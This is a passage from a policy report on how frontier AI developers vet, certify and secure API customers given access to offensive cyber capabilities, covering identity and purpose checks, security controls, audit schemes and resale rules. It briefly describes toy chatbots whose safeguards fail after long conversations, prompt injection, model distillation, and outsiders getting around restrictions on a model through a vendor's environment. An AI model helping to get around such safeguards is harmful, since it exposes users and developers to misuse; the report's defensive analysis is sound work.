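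Even a genuine employee may have no authority to apply on a company's behalf. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, from an owner or administrator of its account, and expects the applicant to use the organisation's email domain if it has one. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider must also complete a setup step in their cloud account, proving that they administer it. These checks show that the applicant controls the account, but the company's managers may not know about the application. When a customer wants to offer a service or product to its own clients, Anthropic also asks for the name and title of a company officer who signs off. It could ask the same of every applicant for the offensive tiers, and confirm the sign-off by phoning the company on a publicly listed number.

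### Evidence of purpose

All applicants describe what their security team does and how it will use Claude. Anyone can write a plausible description, so the developer needs evidence that is hard to fake. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires little beyond the description, the identity check and the applicant's own statement of its security controls. For Red Team Access, the evidence it requires depends on the kind of applicant.

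| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an outside security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months; the team's name, leader and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one of staff certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
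| Testing firm | One of a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; the right to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams; or an accreditation for security testing |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least one year old; public information about its services; at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |

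Government red teams face much the same conditions as in-house teams but do not have to prove they have a security programme. Anthropic prefers evidence its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A screenshot or LinkedIn profile is usually not enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

The route for smaller firms is sensible, because accreditation takes money and time that a competent three-person company may not have. It still excludes a firm in its first year, even if the founders have tested banks' security for a decade. The requirement for established testing firms looks easier to meet, since one recent CVE credit is enough. That credit proves skill, but a criminal can have the same skill. A client reference is better evidence of honesty, because the client trusted the firm with its systems and can say what happened, though a reviewer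 has to phone the client to confirm that the reference is genuine.

The example firm would have to apply as an in-house red team. If it has no security certificate or annual report, it would need to have run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, for a year before applying. It would also need a testing team with certified members, published work or a past test report. Many companies of this size rely on outside testers, in which case Anthropic says the testing firm should apply. The example firm could then pay an approved tester to attack its product and never hold the dangerous access itself. This is probably the best outcome for a firm that needs exploits only a few times a year, because there is one fewer set of credentials to steal.

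### Sanctions, location and changes of use

A developer also has to find out whether the law or its own policy bars it from serving the applicant. Egan and Heim would check customers against two US government lists, one of sanctioned people and organisations and one of foreign organisations under export restrictions. They would also look for connections from a country of concern, board members with close ties to one, and money from unclear sources.

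A name check is cheap, but it catches only people who use their own name or whose ownership of a company is on record. The other signs are weaker because many honest companies have foreign directors or staff who travel, so a developer should treat these signs as reasons to ask further questions. Checking internet addresses can indicate a user's location but not their nationality, which was the test in a June 2026 restriction on access. For example, it would not reveal that a user in Boston holds a foreign passport.

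Customers can also change after a developer approves them. Egan and Heim recommend watching for customers who buy far more computing power than their stated project needs, or whose pattern of use does not fit their stated purpose. Anthropic requires a new approval for each service or product that a customer offers to clients, but lets an administrator add colleagues without reapplying, within each tier's limits. It may also review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

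These rules respond to new products and to bad behaviour. A change of owner is harder to see, since the new owner may keep the same staff, email domain and login. Someone who could not pass the checks might find it easier to buy a small company that has already passed them. Developers could repeat the register and sanctions checks every year and require customers to report a change of control within a few days. Neither would take much of a reviewer's time.

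### What happens when developers ask nothing

Most API customers never see any of these checks. In March 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a test of what developers ask ordinary customers who might be making products for children. Its researchers signed up with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as "PIRG AI Toy Inc", a name that made the likely purpose obvious. The Defender's *'Not for Kids'* quotes the group's finding that every company except Anthropic "asked no substantive vetting questions". Those four asked for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box confirming that the researchers had read the terms. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

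The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. They had reason to test this because four months earlier OpenAI had suspended the toy maker FoloToy, whose bear had told testers how to find and light matches, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

OpenAI told PIRG that its policies forbid any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises minors, and that they apply to every developer on its API. It also said it runs classifiers to help enforce them. OpenAI had said earlier that the toy companies were responsible for keeping children safe. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Defender.

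OpenAI's reply reasonably defends part of its approach. The company does not ban children's products, so an honest answer at sign-up would not have been grounds for refusing PIRG, and classifiers can catch harmful answers whatever a customer said when it signed up. Google's position is weaker because it forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet it did not ask a company with "Toy" in its name what it was making. Landymore adds that PIRG found at least five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini models.

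PIRG tested one sign-up at each company and did not put a toy on sale, so its test can't show whether a developer would have stepped in later. It also doesn't show what Anthropic does with the answers it collects. But even an unverified answer can be useful. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that in a developer's place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. The developer could then send those customers its safety guidance and test their products first. A customer who lied would also have broken its agreement, and the breach would be easy to prove.

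Asking an honest customer about its purpose doesn't show whether it has the skill to make its product safe. In November 2026 PIRG tested seven AI toys, and Cross told CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* that many developers lack the technical skill to make an adult chatbot safe for children. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that one toy's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes of conversation and another's after 30 to 40. A maker that tried its toy for only five minutes could have honestly told an AI developer that the toy was safe. For children's products, evidence of purpose should therefore include the results of long test conversations, just as a penetration tester has to show past work.

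### Fraudulent accounts and copied models

Some customers lie about who they are because they want to copy the model. A rival can send a model many questions and train its own system on the answers, a method called distillation. IT Brew cites a January 2025 Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Distillation gives the rival a model that the original developer can't monitor or switch off, and that may lack the original's safeguards.

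Evidence of purpose does little to stop customers from copying a model. They can do it with ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, so they never need to apply for a restricted tier, and the capability rule that works for exploits would miss them. Identity checks are more useful. Copying takes far more answers than most customers need, but a copier can make each account look normal by spreading the requests over many accounts. Limiting how many organisations one document can verify makes those accounts more expensive to create. Identity checks can also help the developer link seemingly unrelated accounts that share an identity document, an owner or a credit card.

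A copier banned by one developer can still go to another. Egan and Heim recommended that compute providers share information about attempted evasion while protecting customers' privacy. They also asked the US government to explain how far competition law allows this. Frontier developers would need the same guidance, because competitors could also use a shared list of banned customers to agree whom not to serve.

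### Why most rejected applicants may be honest

Even an accurate check can reject far more honest applicants than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. This means it rejects 90 malicious applicants and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its rejections are correct.

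The check is still worth having because it cuts the share of customers who are malicious from 1% to about 0.1%, or 10 out of 9,415. But about five in six rejected applicants have no bad intent, so a developer should not ban a rejected applicant's existing account, or share the applicant's name with other developers, based on one failed check alone.

The share of rejections that are correct also depends on who has to apply. If a scheme covered every API customer and 10 in 10,000 were malicious, the same check would catch 9 of them and reject about 500 honest customers, so fewer than 2% of its rejections would be correct. This is another reason to reserve demanding checks for access to dangerous capabilities, where a larger share of applicants is likely to be malicious.

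A second check can correct some of these mistakes, but the result depends on which customers are checked again. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and uses different evidence, so that its errors are independent of the first check's. The developer could use it to hear appeals from everyone it rejected or to rescreen everyone it was about to admit.

| | One check only | Second check on rejected applicants | Second check on admitted applicants |
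|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 495 | about 25 | about 965 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 15% | 77% | 9% |
| Applications checked twice | 0 | 585 | 9,415 |

Appeals take much less work, since they involve 585 applications rather than 9,415. They let in about 470 honest applicants who had been rejected, along with 9 more malicious ones. If we ignore the reviewers' time, appeals are worthwhile as long as a malicious customer does less than about 52 times as much harm as an honest customer does good.

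That condition is easier to meet in the defensive tier. Anthropic's classifiers still blocked most of the attacks in its test of Defense Access, so a mistaken approval does limited damage and the developer can be generous with appeals. In the offensive tiers, one malicious customer could easily do more than 52 times as much harm as an honest one does good, so it makes more sense to use the second check on applicants the developer is about to admit, and to accept an appeal only with strong new evidence.

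All of this assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A second reviewer who reads the same documents in the same way will probably make the same mistakes, so the appeal will correct few of them. If an applicant failed because a register listed an old company name, someone needs to read the new certificate. An applicant with a blurry passport photo only needs another try, and Anthropic allows several attempts before referring people to a help form.

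Anthropic lets applicants rejected from the programme apply again after seven days, and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. Meanwhile, they keep access to the ordinary models and any lower tier they qualified for, so a wrong rejection harms them less than losing their account would. But repeated applications also help malicious applicants. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, more than half of them would get in by their seventh attempt, six weeks after the first. Reviewers should therefore see an applicant's earlier attempts and ask what has changed since the last one.

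## Setting the security requirements and testing that they are met

Attackers can still steal API access from a customer that has proved its identity and honest purpose. The next part of certification is therefore a list of security controls and a way to check that the customer has them. Writing the list is easier than checking, because most of the controls protect against known kinds of attack.

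### The controls and the attacks they stop

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) asks for something besides a password at login, such as a six-digit code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password. A fake login page can defeat it: the victim types the password and code into the page, and the attacker's software passes them to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login instead uses a passkey, a cryptographic secret held on the person's device or a hardware key. The real site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it only if the browser is at the address where the owner registered the passkey. A fake site has a different address, so the device doesn't sign and the attacker has nothing to pass on.

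Neither kind of login stops a thief who has stolen a login token, like those in the batch that Okta examined. Shorter sessions make a stolen token expire sooner. Malicious software is less likely to get onto managed devices, which the employer configures and can lock or wipe. For example, people are less likely to install a doctored game on a locked-down work laptop than on a family computer.

API keys need separate treatment because a program can't tap a hardware key. If a customer replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment has 3.5 days left on average. Weekly replacement would disable old keys like those GitGuardian found still working years after they leaked. It would do little against a thief who runs up a huge bill within hours, and a spending cap would help more in that case. Replacing keys also doesn't fix the cause of a leak, so a build tool that copies this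 week's key into a public web page will copy next week's key too.

A safer option is to have no long-lived key. Under workload identity federation, the customer's program requests a signed statement of its identity from the cloud service it runs on. The AI developer checks the signature and returns a temporary credential, so a programmer has no lasting secret to publish by mistake. The weak point is then the customer's cloud account, where the intruders in Google's and Mandiant's 2026 cases usually started. A scheme that bans long-lived keys should therefore also cover how the customer protects its cloud login.

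An address allowlist makes a key work only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key is useless on the thief's own computer. A thief who controls a machine inside the customer's network can still use the key, and allowlists are awkward for staff who travel. Outbound network limits restrict where a computer with API access may send data. This makes it harder for an intruder to send out stolen code, and for an AI agent on an authorised test to reach a system outside the agreed target.

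Separate workspaces limit what a thief can reach with one stolen credential. If a company keeps its customer-service chatbot in one workspace and its exploit research in another, a credential stolen from the chatbot does not give access to the research. Background checks are meant to screen out dishonest employees, but they are probably the weakest control here because they can reveal an old conviction but can't predict who will accept a bribe.

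### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic asks for more controls at each tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | MFA; phishing-resistant MFA from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA, plus single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days; turned off altogether in the Claude Console | As for Red Team Access |
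| Devices | No requirement | Controlled by the organisation | Managed, with malware protection |
| Company-domain accounts, outbound network controls, background checks | No requirement | Required | Required |

Single sign-on lets staff reach many services through one company login, so closing that login cuts off a departing employee's access to all of them. Anthropic's list does not include an address allowlist. Customers cannot assign the special access to their default workspace, and Anthropic advises them to keep each tier's access in a separate workspace, role or cloud account.

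The entries for API keys show that the requirement customers sign differs from the one the software enforces. Applicants for Red Team Access state that they replace their keys every seven days, but the Console, the web page where API customers manage their accounts, requires them to turn keys off. A customer that only replaced its keys would find its workspace inactive. From 15 December the Console will also ban keys for Defense Access. Anthropic recommends moving to workload identity federation, which is simple for a firm whose software already runs with a large cloud provider but will probably be harder for an independent researcher who runs scripts on a laptop.

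OpenAI began with individual accounts. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or hardware keys, shortens sessions and alerts the user to each login. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, because a thief who controls someone's phone number could otherwise reset the login. But OpenAI's support staff then cannot restore the account of a user who loses every passkey and recovery key. From 1 June 2026, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber had to turn the setting on to use the most capable cyber models.

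A stricter rule followed on 1 September. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must now use a passkey stored on a physical device or return to the standard level of model access. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported the change on 12 July, so members had some warning. Many software passkeys are copied between a person's devices through a cloud account, and a thief who takes over that account may obtain them. A hardware key prevents this because it never releases its secret. It also makes an approved account harder to sell, because the seller has to hand over the key, though a seller could still log in and run the buyer's requests.

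The April rules were easier on organisations, which could attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant instead of turning on OpenAI's own setting for each person. This is understandable, because employees log in through their employer's system. But it means OpenAI takes a large company's word that it meets a requirement OpenAI enforces directly on individual researchers.

Bargaining power often determines which companies have to prove their security and what they have to prove. Tschider (2024), in *Will a Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Raise All Boats?*, recalls a company that demanded 50 pages of security practices from one of her clients. Two months later, when the client wanted to buy that company's services, the company refused to accept any security terms. A frontier developer has a similar advantage over a 40-person customer, so it could impose controls that do little for security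 and the customer would have to accept them or leave.

### Four kinds of proof

A developer can take the customer's word that a control is in place, accept a certificate the customer already holds, require a new audit, or enforce the control through its own platform.

| Proof | Cost to the customer | Speed | Ways to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Almost nothing | Minutes | Sign a false statement |
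| Existing certificate | Little, if the customer already has one | Minutes to submit, often months to obtain | Forge the report, use a lenient auditor, or leave the weak parts of the business out |
| Commissioned audit | Often thousands or tens of thousands of dollars | Weeks or months | Tidy up for the auditor's visit, or choose a lenient auditor |
| Platform enforcement | The cost of changing the settings | Immediate and continuous | Very hard, but only some controls are visible to the platform |

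Attestations can be wrong even when everyone is honest. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security certificate, and 516 that never had. The second group claimed similar understanding of cyber security and similar confidence in it, although 72% of them used no other security scheme or standard. Pye Tait suspected that they were overconfident. One large business said it had found, through Cyber Essentials, 500 or 600 machines at the end of their working lives that nobody had been monitoring. Before that, an honest manager there might well have signed a statement that the company's computers were up to date.

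The other problem is false statements, and the penalties for them determine how many people will risk making one. Tschider points out that if a company documents a risk and does not remove it, the document can later help prove in court that the company could have foreseen the harm. A customer may therefore prefer a vague attestation to a thorough audit that records its faults.

Platform enforcement avoids both problems for the controls it covers. In the Claude Console, an administrator sees which settings do not meet the requirements, and the workspace stays inactive until they do. The developer can check the key settings itself, without trusting anyone's report, because they are held on its own servers. It can also count users and check email domains. It cannot see whether an employer ran a background check, and it has only a partial view of laptops, although Biometric Update lists device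 health among the signals OpenAI considers. Anthropic relies on attestation for most of the controls that are harder to see.

The example firm's controls bring society a net gain of $40,000 a year, so spending more than that on better proof would use up the whole gain.

The limit on the auditor's fee is lower if the alternative is attestation. Suppose half of such firms would sign and install the controls, while the other half would sign and do nothing. Attestation would then produce an average net gain of $20,000 per firm at almost no cost. An audit that made every firm comply would produce $40,000 per firm minus the auditor's fee, so it would be better only if the fee was below $20,000. If only one firm in ten would lie, the fee would have to be below $4,000.

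An audit is worth much more when a breach would do more harm. If a breach would cost other people $40 million rather than $4 million, and half the firms would lie in their attestations, the same audit would be worth up to $380,000 a year. This supports commissioned audits of customers with access to the most dangerous capabilities. For most other customers, a developer would do better to enforce controls in its own software than to have customers attest to them.

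### What the certificates test and omit

Anthropic accepts two documents as evidence that an in-house red team belongs to an organisation with a security programme. One is a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. To get it, a company chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses their risks, selects controls and records its reasons. An auditor then checks that this process exists and that people follow it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Because the company chooses the scope, a valid certificate may cover its head office but not the team that uses the AI model.

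The other is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type I report covers their design on a single date, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Security is always included, and the company decides whether to add subjects such as privacy and availability. The company also writes its own controls, so one that promises to replace its keys weekly and one that promises to do so yearly can both receive a favourable opinion. The report describes any failures the auditor found, so a reviewer has to read it, not just check that it exists.

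Cyber Essentials is more prescriptive than ISO/IEC 27001. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection from malware and prompt updates. At the basic level, a board member signs a self-assessment and an assessor reviews it. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Of 53 organisations Pye Tait surveyed that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result fits the way ISO/IEC 27001 works, because a company can manage its risks systematically and still decide to leave out a basic control.

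None of these schemes was designed around AI products. A company could pass all of them even if its chatbot followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page (prompt injection). An auditor would also have no particular reason to talk to an AI toy long enough to see its safeguards fail, as PIRG did.

Two newer standards are meant to fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. A company must assess and keep reviewing the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and assign responsibility for them. An auditor checks this process but does not have to test the product by attacking it. AIUC-1, which the AI Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. It requires repeated technical tests of the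 agent itself, so it is closer to what a developer would want from a customer that sells a chatbot. The AI Underwriting Company also arranges insurance for AI agents, a business that will suffer if careless certificates lead to claims but also grows when more companies pass.

Neither AI standard replaces the older ones, because even an agent that resists every hidden instruction doesn't protect a company if the engineer who runs the agent has an infected laptop. Both AI standards are also so new that there is little evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer incidents.

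### Whether certification improves security

Cyber Essentials is probably the best-studied of these certificates. Pye Tait describes two technical studies of it by Such and colleagues. In the 2015 study, they judged that the scheme's controls would mitigate 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. In the 2019 study, they found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls mitigated 69% of these fully and 29% partly. The studies show what the controls can do when a company applies them, but not how many certified companies keep applying them between assessments.

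Insurance data come closer to measuring real harm. Pye Tait cites 2022 data in which organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations that had the same policy without it. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. In a speech published by the UK government, a minister said the country could "now prove" that the scheme worked.

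The difference in claims doesn't prove that certification reduces them, because organisations that choose to be certified may already have been more careful than the rest. Certified organisations in Pye Tait's survey gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 when asked how far they would have put each group of controls in place without the scheme. Pye Tait warns that they may have overstated this. If they were right, most of the difference in claims existed before they were certified.

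The example firm's controls break even if they cut the chance of a breach by 30%, from 4% to 2.8%. If certification also reduced claims by only 30%, certified organisations would have had to make about 71% fewer claims than the others before certification to end up with 80% fewer afterwards. A gap that large is possible but looks unlikely, so the insurance figures give some support to the view that basic controls are worth having. They are weaker evidence for the controls for API customers, which cost the example firm much more than a basic certificate and protect different things. For example, updating every laptop doesn't stop a build tool from publishing an API key.

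Self-selection is less of a problem in a case described by the NCSC, because a large British wealth manager asked its whole network of more than 2,800 independent firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. Security incidents fell by around 80%. However, the NCSC gives no comparison group, and the wealth manager may have made other improvements at the same time. Among certified organisations in Pye Tait's survey, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

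Few companies have also joined the scheme voluntarily. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that after nearly ten years, fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations were certified. The share was 3.8% among private businesses with 10 to 49 staff, which would include the example firm. The most common main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it.

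A frontier developer could produce better evidence than any of this. It could introduce a new requirement to a randomly chosen half of its eligible customers in January and to the rest in July, then compare the number of credentials stolen from each group in the months between. It would already have the account records needed for this comparison.

### Payment cards and the problem of keeping up

Since 2004, the payment card industry has required shops and payment firms that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. A developer might set a similar threshold for API customers, based on their spending.

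The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, attackers used a login stolen from one of its refrigeration contractors to take the details of about 40 million payment cards. A company can therefore suffer a large breach soon after being certified, although one case can't show that the standard fails to reduce breaches.

Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that the share still meeting it in full between yearly assessments fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. These companies had strong reason to comply at the yearly assessment, but in 2019 most no longer met the standard in full when checked later.

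Defenders of the standard have often replied that investigators rarely find a breached company that was fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators who know that a breach happened will search until they find a failed control, and nobody searches as hard at companies that weren't breached. In a fair test, inspectors would examine breached and unbreached companies in the same way, without knowing which were which.

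### When the wrong applicants want the certificate

A certificate can even be a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites with and without a seal from a company called TRUSTe. He used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board he sat. The tests gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed its downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

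Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which happens when an offer attracts the people one would least like to accept it. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous one does, because visitors already trust the famous one. If the certifier checks little, dubious sites will apply more often and most will get through. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's figures, untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal.

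TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither fact contradicts Edelman, since a certifier can reject 12% of a bad pool of applicants and still end up with a poor group of certified sites. TRUSTe had a better defence, which was that its rules concerned privacy while SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, so some sites failed a test of conduct that the seal did not cover. Edelman answered that ordinary visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An API customer's certificate could mislead its clients in the same way if it covers only how the customer stores its keys and the clients assume that it covers the product.

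BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did better. It required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, and only 3 of the 287 sites that held it failed. These numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically reliable, but the seal clearly did not have TRUSTe's problem. However, BBBOnLine had a backlog, reported only 631 certificates in all, and later closed to new applicants. Anthropic's late reviews for Red Team Access suggest that a careful scheme for API customers could run into the same difficulty.

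People who want to misuse a model's most dangerous abilities have more to gain from certification than TRUSTe's applicants did. A certified tier that relied on attestation alone could therefore attract a larger share of malicious customers than the API as a whole. Identity checks and evidence of past work make that less likely.

### Google's assessment for apps that read Gmail

The closest precedent is Google's security requirement for outside apps that ask permission to read a user's Gmail, for example to sort receipts or schedule meetings. In October 2018 Google announced that apps that send this data to their own servers would need a security assessment from an outside firm. It said the assessment would cost the developer between $15,000 and $75,000, or more for complex products, and most of these apps would have to repeat it every year. Apps that kept the data on the user's device were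 exempt.

Google was in much the same position as a frontier developer today. It controlled the API, it could cut off an app that failed, and its users would be harmed if an app leaked their mail. The scope rule was also based on capability, meaning what data an app could reach, rather than on how much the app's maker spent.

Cost was the main difficulty. A $15,000 fee is small for a large company but can exceed the yearly income of a one-person app. In March 2019 IFTTT, a service that links apps together, dropped most of its Gmail features, saying it would have had to rebuild much of its system to keep them. For the example firm, a $15,000 assessment would leave $25,000 of the $40,000 net gain from good controls, while a $75,000 assessment would cost far more than the controls are worth to society.

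Google later replaced the single assessment with the Cloud Application Security Assessment, which has several levels. The lowest relies largely on the app maker's own answers, and the highest involves full testing by an approved laboratory. Google assigns the level based on the app's risk, and the cheaper levels cost a small fraction of the original fee. An AI developer could start with such levels so that small customers don't have to choose between paying for the most thorough test and leaving in the scheme's first year.

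The exemption for data that stayed on the user's device is worth copying too. It let app makers avoid the assessment by removing the danger. A frontier developer could similarly waive an audit of how a customer stores users' conversations if the customer doesn't store them.

### Who pays the auditor

TRUSTe collected up to $7,999 a year from each company it certified and earned nothing from companies it refused. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. An auditor whom the customer picks and pays faces the same temptation to be lenient, because a customer who expects a strict audit can hire someone else.

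Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors of AI developers disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes schemes in which the state approves private verifiers but developers choose and pay them.

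A simpler remedy is available for API customers because the frontier developer can stand between the customer and the auditor. The developer could collect a fixed fee from each customer, assign an auditor at random from an approved list, and pay the auditor the same amount whatever the result. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this arrangement. Esther Duflo and colleagues, who published the results in 2013, assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those hired by the factories, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

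### Fabricated and outdated reports

A more serious accusation concerns Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold software to help companies get through SOC 2 and other security assessments quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged that Delve produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent its clients to audit firms that approved whatever they received (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group were former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet, and they claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

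According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve denied the allegations, saying that it did not issue reports, that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions, and that what its accusers called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The accusers were anonymous, and their claims remain allegations. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, because many companies adopt the same policies, but they would not explain identical test results well, since two companies rarely have the same faults.

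The clients may have been victims, since a company that paid for a worthless report could have passed it to its own customers in good faith. Inc. reports that several AI companies, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to rival platforms. IANS Research warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certificates, which gives a frontier developer a reason to check a certificate before accepting it.

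A frontier developer could spot such reports by searching for identical passages across the reports it would receive from thousands of customers, which would take a few minutes. A bank that buys software from a single supplier sees only one report and has nothing to compare it with. The developer could also ask the audit firm whether it had issued the report, and check that the firm had a licence.

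Genuine reports also go out of date. A SOC 2 Type II report for a period that ended in March does not cover a login system the customer installed in June. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. For an API customer, the triggers could be limited to a new login system, a change of cloud provider, a change of owner or a theft of credentials. Any of these would require new evidence on the affected controls, while the rest of the certificate stayed in force.

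### How much confidence a check can give

Brundage and colleagues also suggest four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for audits of the companies that train the most capable models, so applying them to those companies' customers extends the proposal.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice in AI, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant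 deception by the company.

Much of this does not fit an API customer. A 40-person firm has no training process or model internals to inspect, and auditing its effect on society would make no sense. The useful idea is that every certificate should state how far it depends on the customer's own word. An auditor who picks five of the example firm's laptops at random and takes login records directly from its systems provides more confidence than one who reads its policies and interviews its manager, even if both reach the same conclusion.

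High confidence in narrow claims may be easier to reach for customers than for developers. A frontier developer can confirm that a customer's workspace has no API keys without asking the customer, but would find it much harder to confirm that no employee ever copies the model's answers to a personal computer. An accurate certificate would therefore give a separate confidence level for each control, high for API key settings and low for staff habits.

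## Rules for customers who pass access on

A certificate covers the customer's own staff, laptops and API keys. Many customers pass their access on to other people by building the model into a product, running a service for clients or giving a contractor a login. The developer has not checked these people, so it has to decide how much they may do with that access.

### Who controls the key, the prompts and the output

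An outsider's control over the model depends on who holds the credential, who writes the prompts and who sees the model's unedited output.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key or login | Who writes the prompts | Who sees the raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or other open-ended product | The customer | End users | End users |
| Product with fixed functions | The customer | The customer's software | The customer's software |
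| Service for clients | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Contractor in the customer's account | The contractor, with a login from the customer | The contractor | The contractor |
| Access through a cloud platform | The customer, through its cloud account | The customer | The customer; the developer may see only usage data |

If a chatbot passes questions and answers along unchanged, its end user can get almost anything the account holder can, even without the API key. A client who receives only a written report gets the findings but no control over the model.

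Customers with ordinary access may build products with it but generally may not resell the access itself. Anthropic's terms for US government orders, for example, let customers use its models in products for their own customers and end users. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to transfer API keys, lease out an account or share one login among several people. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a similar ban on resale in Anthropic's commercial terms, with an exception for resale that Anthropic approves. The distinction makes sense because a customer that runs a product can still block a bad user, but one that has sold its key can only cancel the key.

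Contractors are easy to overlook because they look like employees. Anthropic requires everyone whom a customer adds to its special access to meet the tier's security requirements. A freelancer with a personal laptop could therefore help with defensive work but not join a red team, because the organisation must control the devices a red team uses. Developers need to be as strict with their own suppliers. In April 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), outsiders got around the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors.

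Adding partners makes such a failure more likely. If 50 partners each had the example firm's 4% yearly chance of a serious breach, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 87%. Good controls at every partner would lower this only to 64%. A developer therefore also has to limit how many partners get the most dangerous access and how much each can do with it.

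### Anthropic's three classes of external use

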